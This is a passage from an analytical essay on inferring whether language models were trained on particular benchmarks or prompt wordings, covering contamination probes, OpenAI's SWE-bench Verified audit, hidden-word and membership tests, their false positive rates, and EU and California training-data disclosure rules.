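Traces like the brackets turn up by chance. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) instead asked 12 models to write training examples for 16 named classification tasks. They counted a success if the model produced examples of the right kind, even if these didn't match the dataset's own, because they wanted to know whether the model had seen the task at all. If it had, its results on that task would no longer be truly zero-shot.

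OpenAI's newer models produced examples for more tasks:

| Model | Training data up to | Tasks with examples, out of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| davinci | October 2019 | 0 |
| text-davinci-001 | October 2019 | 3 |
| text-davinci-002 | June 2021 | 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | June 2021 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | September 2021 | 13 |

Zero-shot performance rose over the same series, and Li and Flanigan regard this parallel as strong evidence that the models improved because they had been exposed to the tasks. Another possible explanation is that the newer models were better at following instructions, which would help them both write examples and do the tasks.

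Li and Flanigan point out that from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, performance rose on datasets released before 2021 and fell on newer ones, whereas a general improvement should have helped with both. Exposure is therefore plausibly part of the explanation, though the comparison doesn't show how large a part.

The zero for davinci is uninformative because OpenAI hadn't tuned that model to follow instructions, so it couldn't respond properly to a request for examples, whatever was in its training data. The same is true of five of the seven open models in the study. Davinci and text-davinci-001 have the same data cutoff, so the increase from 0 to 3 tasks in the table could come entirely from instruction tuning.

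Li and Flanigan could search the published tuning data for two tuned open models, Alpaca and Vicuna. They found examples of a task in six cases, two for Alpaca and four for Vicuna, but asking the models for examples had worked in only two of the six. Six cases are too few to estimate the hit rate reliably, but failing to extract examples is clearly weak evidence that the data contains none, even for tuned models.

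False positives are a bigger concern. Four of the 16 datasets came out in 2022 or 2023, after the data cutoffs of the last three OpenAI models in the table. These models should have failed on all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but they produced examples in five. Li and Flanigan suggest that the datasets' creators may have tried the data on OpenAI's models before publication, and that OpenAI may then have trained on those inputs.

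This seems possible for text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo. It seems less likely for text-davinci-002, which produced examples for FOMC, a 2023 dataset about central bank statements. OpenAI released that model in January 2022, so the dataset's creators would have had to send OpenAI their data about a year or more before publishing. The model may instead have made up suitable examples from the description in the prompt. If all five successes were made up this way, the false positive rate would be 42%.

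A stricter test by Li and Flanigan counts only exact matches. It uses Spider, a dataset in which the model turns a question into a database query. They left the names of the tables and columns out of the prompt, so a model that reproduced a query exactly had to get those names from somewhere else. Across models, the number of exact matches correlated strongly with accuracy on the task. (They give 0.88 as the correlation in one place and as its square in another.)

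Exact matches are much better evidence than examples that only resemble the dataset's, but some are still easy to guess. In a hypothetical case, someone counting the singers in an unseen database would probably try `SELECT count(*) FROM singer`. Matches are convincing when the names are odd or abbreviated. The correlation also doesn't show that exposure caused the accuracy, since more capable models would be better at both guessing names and writing queries.

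### OpenAI's audit of a coding benchmark

An investigator can have another language model search for a prompt that reveals traces of the dataset, instead of sending every model the same request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an audit. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each from a real problem that programmers reported and fixed in a public software project. The model being tested gets the report and the old code and has to write a fix, which hidden tests check.

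OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

The audit worked as follows:

1. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests.
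2. It then questioned three models, OpenAI's own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns. It could change its approach after each reply, including the system prompt and the prefilled beginning of the answer.
3. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained.
4. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much in its questions.
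5. OpenAI's researchers read the strong cases that they published.

OpenAI concludes that all the models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training. It published one example for each:

| Model | Hint in the question | What the model reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Task ID and part of the description | The condition that the fix added |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task ID and the subject of the change | The changed lines and the comment above them, word for word |
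| Gemini 3 Flash | Task ID | Details of the description, and the fix with its line numbers |

These examples are not equally strong evidence. GPT-5.2 was given the hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Its fix also covered a missing password, which wasn't in the hint but was in the original fix. A careful programmer might well have added that check without having seen the original.

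Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment that nobody would guess, along with the lines below it. Both were in the project's public code until the fix deleted them, so Claude could have learned them from the old code without seeing the fix or the benchmark.

Gemini 3 Flash produced the most convincing example because its hint contained so little. Even so, the task ID includes the number of the original change on GitHub, where the project is hosted, so Gemini could have learned the connection there rather than from SWE-bench. This hardly matters for comparing coding scores, because the model has seen the solution either way, but it does matter for reconstructing the training recipe, because a model trained on public code was not necessarily trained on the benchmark.

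OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks gave strong evidence. With 500 tasks, three models and 15 turns, GPT-5 had up to 22,500 chances to get a striking reply, and it had the answer it was trying to elicit. The audit also had no proper negative control, such as tasks based on fixes that programmers wrote after the models were trained.

A partial substitute is SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which OpenAI used the same procedure. OpenAI found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and less severe, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. This suggests that the procedure doesn't produce strong cases wherever it is used. The comparison is imperfect because SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer, so their fixes may be harder to reproduce. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro at the time but withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding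 that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

### Hiding the words that are hardest to guess

A more systematic approach is to choose details in advance that a model could hardly guess. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, do this by measuring the surprisal of each word w,

I(w) = −log P(w | context).

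The less probable a word is in its context, the higher its surprisal. For example, "radar" has high surprisal in a sentence about two people who sit still "with our radar humming", because few readers would expect it.

The closed model's probabilities aren't available, so the researchers estimate surprisal with BERT, a small older model that is unlikely to have memorized much. They hide one improbable word at a time and ask the closed model to fill it in. They can first give the same question to small instruction-tuned models and drop any word that those models can guess.

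They tested this on about 8,000 book excerpts. Roughly half came from popular books, which they assumed the models had seen, and the rest from books published in 2023, after the models' training. An excerpt counted as memorized if the model filled in at least two hidden words correctly. For comparison, they also had the models continue each excerpt from its first 50 words. In the table, precision is the share of flagged excerpts that came from the popular books, and recall is the share of popular-book excerpts that the test flagged. Both are in percent:

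| Model | Test | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Continue the text | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4 | Hidden character names | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4 | Hidden improbable words | 81.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Continue the text | 53.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Hidden character names | 83.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Hidden improbable words | 75.8 | 11.7 |

The hidden words are clearly more informative than continuations, whose precision is close to the 50% expected by chance. But GPT-4's results with character names still imply a false positive rate of about 16%. If only one text in ten had been in the training data, two out of three flagged texts would be false alarms.

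The low recall for GPT-3.5 again shows that a negative result is weak evidence. Ravichander and colleagues point out that the method can find only what a model has memorized, and larger models memorize more. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 filled in about seven times as many improbable words as the 7-billion-parameter version.

For benchmarks, the researchers ran a controlled test. They took GPQA, which came out after GPT-3.5's training data ended, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on it. These are the percentages of hidden words that the model filled in correctly:

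| How the words were chosen | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT picks informative words (an earlier method) | 38.8 | 88.8 |
| Improbable words | 17.0 | 89.5 |
| Improbable words, filtered | 6.6 | 84.8 |

With the earlier method, GPT-3.5 got more than a third of the words right on questions it had almost certainly never seen. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned model couldn't tell how many of its correct answers were guesses. Choosing the words carefully reduces correct guesses much more than it reduces recall.

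The same method found little trace of the test sets of two older benchmarks. GPT-3.5 filled in 2 of 86 filtered words from CommonsenseQA. In the revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues include CommonsenseQA among the datasets that ChatGPT was probably tuned on with CoT. The probes neither support nor refute this, because Ravichander and colleagues used a later version of the model, and developers would normally train on the training split.

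GPT-4 correctly filled in 7 of 51 missing words from ARC-Challenge, or 13.7%, which the researchers call slight evidence of contamination. That may overstate the result, because the 95% margin is about nine points either way, so the true rate could be as low as the 6.6% that GPT-3.5 reached on unseen questions. A model that knows school science could also guess one of the words, "photosynthesis", from a question that asks what the process produces.

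### Checks for false traces

A model asked for its training examples may invent them. To measure how often this happens, an investigator can ask for examples from a dataset that doesn't exist, or from one that is newer than the model. If the model produces these as readily as examples from the suspected dataset, only exact matches count as evidence. Details that are hard to guess, such as the name Maila, are also better evidence than typical sentences.

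When a second model asks the questions and knows the answer, the main danger is that its prompts contain hints. The investigator should keep the whole conversation and count only details that appear nowhere in it before the tested model's reply. Giving the questioning model a false but plausible fix for some of the tasks would be a stronger check. If the tested model then produces the false fix, the questions are leaking information. OpenAI's second judge looked for leaks in the transcripts, but testing with false fixes would measure how often leaks produce a convincing result.

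For a shared convention such as the box, the investigator should find out who else uses it. If it was common before the dataset existed, or if nearly every developer's models use it, it is weak evidence of this dataset. The brackets are much stronger evidence, because OpenAI introduced them for GSM8K and few people have a reason to adopt them.

A trace copied from another model is harder to rule out, because developers often train on other models' replies, and those replies can contain the trace. In Li and Flanigan's study, Vicuna was the only open model that produced examples of any task, and its developers had tuned it on ChatGPT conversations. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a large set of GSM8K-style problems written by GPT-3.5-turbo. Training on them raised a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 44.6% to 68.2%. The solutions in this set are Python programs, so they probably wouldn't pass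 on the brackets, but ordinary chat replies could.

Dates can help, because a model can't have copied a trace from replies that didn't exist yet. For ChatGPT in early 2023, the most likely earlier source is OpenAI's models from 2021, which Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned on GSM8K. If ChatGPT learned the brackets from those models' replies, the trace would still lead back to the dataset, though indirectly. For a model released today, the brackets are weaker evidence that its developer used GSM8K, because the model could have learned them from the many other models' replies now in circulation.

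Conversely, a missing trace doesn't prove that the dataset wasn't in the training data. Developers can easily remove the brackets, and Hugging Face also hosts a copy of GSM8K without them. A model trained on that copy would never show this trace.

Providers can also suppress traces after training. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and submitted 100 articles that GPT-4 had allegedly reproduced nearly verbatim. By May 2024, Ravichander and colleagues could no longer get exact copies, which they attribute to further training or a filter on the output. Asking the model to continue the articles from their opening words then identified them as training data no better than guessing, with a precision of 46.7%. Asking GPT-4 to fill in hidden improbable words still reached 64.7%, so when one kind of probe finds nothing, it is worth trying another.

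## How strong a claim the evidence can support

An outsider can measure how often a membership test gives false positives on open models or on newly written problems, but neither figure is the false positive rate for the closed model in question. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can bound that rate for a large commercial model. If so, a membership test can't prove to a judge that a developer used somebody's data, however well the test performs in experiments. The researchers accept three other kinds of evidence.

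### The missing comparison

A false positive is a positive result on a model that the developer trained without the data. To make this precise, Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who has collected a training set that includes the suspected data x, and who then flips a coin to decide whether to remove x before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer removed it. If T is the test result and S is the range of results that count as positive, then

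FPR = P(T ∈ S | the developer trained without x),

where the probability covers the randomness of training. Measuring it directly would mean training the model many times without x and counting the positives. For ChatGPT, an outsider has neither the training set nor the procedure, and couldn't afford the runs.

Researchers usually run the test on the same model with other material that the developer can't have used. Zhang and colleagues object that this averages over materials instead of over training runs. In their example, a model trained without the material in question, x, has a low loss on x (it predicts the text well) half the time by chance, but always has a high loss on other new material. A test that treats low loss as a sign of training then has a false positive rate of 50% on x but 0% on the other material. Similarly, a model trained on neither GSM8K nor a set of newly written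 problems might happen to write out its steps only on GSM8K.

This kind of luck may be a small problem in practice. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for an open model, OLMo 2 1B. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training with some documents swapped in, and used the developer's own run as the version without them. They also compared two official runs that differed only in the order of the data. On documents that neither run had used, the log-probability per token differed by an average of 0.0001, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. This noise made up about 12% of the variance in the effect they were trying to detect. A habit such as writing steps could vary more between runs than average probabilities do, but nobody seems to have measured that.

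A bigger problem is that the suspected data and the controls differ in more than whether the model was trained on them. Publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web without the books would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter", because of the reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about them. The same problem affects GSM8K, because people have quoted its problems for years, sometimes with "Let's think step by step", while nobody has discussed a control problem that an investigator wrote last week.

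Banaei and colleagues observed a related effect when they swapped in a large number of arXiv papers. The log-probability per token of other arXiv papers rose by 0.0421, and that of the swapped-in papers rose by 0.0232 more than that. Someone who compared the two models without matched controls would attribute the whole increase for a swapped-in paper to that paper itself, when most of it probably came from similar papers.

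*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership tests tend to flag close neighbors of the training examples, with a false positive rate up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. The paper compares this to DNA evidence, where the probability of a chance match has to be calculated for the relevant population. If the claim is that a model was tuned on GSM8K with "Let's think step by step", the relevant neighbors are other word problems with that instruction, and GSM8K with similar instructions. A false positive rate measured on translation tasks would be far too low.

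### Attempts to repair the tests

One way to get better controls is to generate them. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) trains a text generator on the suspected dataset and uses its output as text the suspected model was not trained on. Since generated text may still be recognizable, the method compares a classifier that uses only the text with one that also uses the suspected model's response to it. If the second classifier does better, that is evidence that the model was trained on the dataset. The paper reports high confidence with few false positives. The method deals with differences in style, but probably not with the effects of publication, because the generated text was never published on the web either.

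Other researchers limit a different error rate, the expected share of flagged items that were not in the training data. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) do this in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) has the same aim. But Zhao and colleagues assume that the tester has data from the same distribution as the developer's training set, and researchers disagree about whether an outsider can get such data.

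Limiting false positives can also leave little to report. Banaei and colleagues used the run that lacked the documents as their reference, which no outsider would have, and still detected only 3.8% of the documents at a false positive rate of 1%. When they applied a standard correction to keep false discoveries at 5%, their main measure identified none.

The tests worked much better on collections of documents than on single ones. Thirteen matched pairs, each with one document that was in training and one that wasn't, gave an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With only an earlier published checkpoint as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs. An outsider can therefore test for a whole dataset more reliably than for a single example, if good controls and a close reference model exist. No such reference exists for ChatGPT, and tests without one stayed near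 chance.

### Three kinds of proof

Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from random canaries, watermarks and extraction, because none of them requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the data. They wrote about texts, so their methods need some adapting to work for a (task, instruction) pair.

A canary is a piece of text that the owner picks at random from N possibilities and publishes with the data, for example a random identifier hidden in a news article. The owner then ranks all N possibilities by how likely each seems, from the model's responses, to have been in its training data. If the model didn't train on the chosen one, the chance that it ranks among the top k is at most k/N, because the owner picked it at random and only k possibilities can rank that high. This bound holds for any model.

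A dataset's creator could make it easier to test whether a later model was tuned on the dataset by choosing the wording of its instructions at random. Suppose the creator writes 1,000 suitable wordings, draws one at random and publishes the dataset with it. The test flags a later model if it does better on the dataset with the published wording than with all but at most nine of the others. Its false positive rate is then at most 1%, as long as ties count against the published wording. Some wordings may work well for other reasons, but the creator is unlikely to have drawn one of them. A test based on "Let's think step by step" lacks this protection, since people chose that phrase because it worked.

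A dataset creator could test whether a model learned the pairing by randomly assigning 20 wordings to 20 new datasets. A model that had learned all the wordings and all the datasets separately would, on average, do best with the assigned wording on one dataset out of 20. If a model did so on ten, that would be very strong evidence that it had learned the pairing. The test works only if nobody repeats the datasets and their wordings elsewhere, and it would not detect tuning by a developer who replaced the wordings. The wordings must also be assigned before training, so it is too late to use this test for GSM8K.

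To watermark text, its owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then writes with slightly more green words than usual. A model trained on the text picks up this preference, which researchers can detect even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked. A five-word instruction is too short to carry a watermark. The worked solutions could carry one, but detecting it would show only that the developer used the solutions. Using a different key for the solutions under each instruction might reveal which solutions were paired with which instruction, but this would need testing.

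Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the data, and it is the only one of these methods that works for data already published. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly

FPR ≲ |P| / |U|,

where |P| is the number of prompts the investigator may try and |U| is the number of plausible outputs, assuming that all of them are about equally likely. Take an invented case with 100 prompts. If a solution has 50 points at which two continuations are equally plausible, |U| is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and the rate is negligible. If there are only 200 plausible ways to ask for steps, the rate for an instruction is up to 0.5. For a famous phrase it would be worse, because the phrase is much more likely than its alternatives.

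To prove that a pair was in the tuning data, extraction would therefore have to make the model reproduce the task, the instruction and a long, distinctive response together, without being given any of them in the prompt. Even then, all three might have come from a single web page in the pretraining data. The calculator brackets that ChatGPT wrote are partial evidence of this kind, since they point to GSM8K's solutions but not to an instruction.

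### From a test result to a degree of belief

Evidence that falls short of proof can still change how likely a claim is. Bayes' rule gives the probability of training after a positive result as

P(H | S) = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the probability before the test, h is the hit rate and f is the false positive rate. The table uses invented numbers, with p = 0.3 and h = 0.8:

| False positive rate | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
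| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.08 |

The same positive result leaves an investigator doubtful if the false positive rate is 0.5 and fairly confident if it is 0.05. An investigator who thinks the two rates are equally likely has to use their average, 0.275, and arrives at a probability of 0.55. Uncertainty about the false positive rate therefore limits how much a positive result can raise anyone's confidence. Using the average takes the objection of Zhang and colleagues into account without discarding the test.

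The chance that a flagged document was in the training data also depends on what share of all candidates were. Banaei and colleagues measured a detection rate of 3.8% for training documents, with 1% of other documents wrongly flagged. At those rates, 79% of flagged documents would be training data if half of all candidates were, 17% if 5% were, and 0.8% if 0.2% were. An investigator who tries hundreds of datasets on a model is closer to the 0.2% case than to the 50% case.

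The initial probability that a developer used a dataset with a particular prompt has to be lower than the probability that it used the dataset at all. An investigator might give a 70% chance that the developer used GSM8K and, if it did, a 30% chance that it used "Let's think step by step" with it. The initial probability that it used both together is then 21%. Evidence that shows only exposure to GSM8K can raise the 70% but doesn't change the 30%.

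### Several tests on one model

Prompt tests on the same model are rarely independent, so multiplying their results can overstate the evidence. With a hit rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, one positive result raises the probability in the invented example from 0.3 to 0.87, and a second, independent one would raise it to 0.99. But a model with a general habit of writing steps will write them unasked on GSM8K, gain little from a CoT instruction and lose accuracy when the prompt demands an immediate answer. It will probably do the same on AQuA. One habit can therefore produce half a dozen results that look like separate pieces of evidence.

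The correct calculation uses the probability of the second result given that the first was positive. Suppose the second test is positive in 95% of such cases if the developer trained on the pair and in 80% if it didn't. Then a positive second result multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, which raises the probability from 0.87 to 0.89.

Zhao and colleagues point out that tests also become dependent when an investigator calibrates many of them on the same set of controls. An unlucky set distorts all of them at once, and many standard corrections for multiple tests don't allow for this. More material doesn't remove a bias that all of it shares. For example, Banaei and colleagues note that the rise in the probability of unseen arXiv papers doesn't average out in a larger collection.

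A second test adds the most evidence when its false alarms have different causes from the first test's. A general habit can't explain why a model produces GSM8K's brackets. A popular web page that prints them could, but it wouldn't explain why the model does better with one wording of an instruction on GSM8K but not on matched new problems. Finding both effects in the same model would be much stronger evidence than finding two kinds of CoT gain.

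### What OpenAI's disclosure settles

GPT-4 offers a partial check on inferences about training data, because OpenAI has confirmed that the model's pretraining data included parts of the MATH and GSM8K training sets. OpenAI held back a portion of those sets, so GPT-4 may or may not have seen any particular example. The included examples were a tiny fraction of the pretraining data, and OpenAI described the resulting GSM8K score as between few-shot transfer and full tuning on the benchmark.

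OpenAI's report doesn't mention "Let's think step by step" or any other instruction used with these data. OpenAI looked for GSM8K test questions in the pretraining data and estimated an overlap of about 1%. It thought exam questions were unlikely to be in the much smaller dataset for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but didn't check. So even for GPT-4, the disclosure confirms that the model was trained on a particular dataset but leaves open whether that dataset was paired with a particular instruction.

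The disclosure is weaker evidence about ChatGPT because it covers only GPT-4. The report does not state whether GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time, was trained on the same data. A company would probably reuse useful data, so the disclosure is a good reason to start from a higher probability that ChatGPT was trained on GSM8K. But it does not test the inference that Chen and colleagues made from prompts, which was about the instruction as well as the data.

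The held-back portion could be more useful than the disclosure. If OpenAI chose it at random and published the list, outsiders could compare problems the model had trained on with problems of the same source, style and age that it hadn't. They could then measure how well a test identifies which individual GSM8K examples a large closed model was trained on, which nobody can do now. But the held-back problems would be poor controls for a claim about the whole dataset, because training on the rest of GSM8K would also affect the model's responses to them.

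### What developers have to disclose

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers have until August 2027 to do this for models already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies to every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so in principle it covers the tuning mix.

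However, the template requires far too little detail to identify tasks or instructions. Providers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text, that they used. If a developer used a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens. GSM8K's training split has about 7,500 short problems, or perhaps two million tokens. Providers need to give only a narrative description of data that people wrote or labeled for them. They don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or list individual works, partly to protect trade secrets.

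OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. It mentions that models may have generated examples for instruction following, reasoning and coding, and that OpenAI and its vendors created data for "a wide variety of tasks". It doesn't list the tasks or give any instruction wordings or proportions. OpenAI's voluntary remark about GSM8K in 2023 was more specific than anything in this summary.

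Other providers have been similarly vague. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, and none from the major providers. The AI Accountability Lab counted 39 by August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and mostly graded them C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. Most providers that named Common Crawl didn't give the version, so nobody can look up which pages it contained.

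Enforcement may improve this somewhat. The EU's AI Office can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. But a summary could follow the template perfectly and still leave out GSM8K and every instruction used with it, and the Office doesn't check whether a provider trained on a particular work.

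California's disclosure law has produced no more detail so far. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalized. Someone who wants to know whether a model was tuned on a particular (task, instruction) pair therefore still has to infer it from the model's outputs or ask the developer.

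### Wordings for a conclusion

Investigators can avoid most overclaiming by choosing a sentence that matches their evidence. The following are ordered from weakest to strongest, with GSM8K and "Let's think step by step" as the example:

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| "On GSM8K, the model behaves as a model trained on this pair would." | Counts of unasked steps, CoT gains with their baseline and margin of error, a dated model version and the raw replies |
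| "The model treats GSM8K differently from similar new problems." | The same measurements on closely matched new problems, under several system messages |
| "The developer probably trained the model on GSM8K or on text derived from it." | A distinctive trace that is rare in other models, or a dataset test with a low false positive rate on close neighbors |
| "The developer probably trained the model on GSM8K with this instruction." | A lead for the exact wording that is larger on GSM8K than on matched problems and missing from other developers' models, plus error rates from open models, including some tuned on the task alone |
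| "The developer trained the model on this pair." | The developer's records or a specific disclosure, a randomly assigned wording, or long verbatim extraction of task, instruction and response together |

Every "probably" should come with the starting probability and the assumed error rates, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own. Replacing "trained" with "tuned" in any of these sentences adds a claim about the stage of training, and supporting that claim requires a statement or records from the developer.

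The accuracies that Chen and colleagues report for ChatGPT support the first wording for GSM8K. The brackets support the third, although one printed reply is weak evidence. The study does not support the fourth.

Claims of absence have to be weaker, because the hit rate on a large closed model is unknown. If the test in the invented example caught only 20% of true cases, at a false positive rate of 0.05, a negative result would lower the probability that the developer used the pair only from 0.3 to 0.27. A negative result can therefore support little more than "We found no sign that the developer used this pair."
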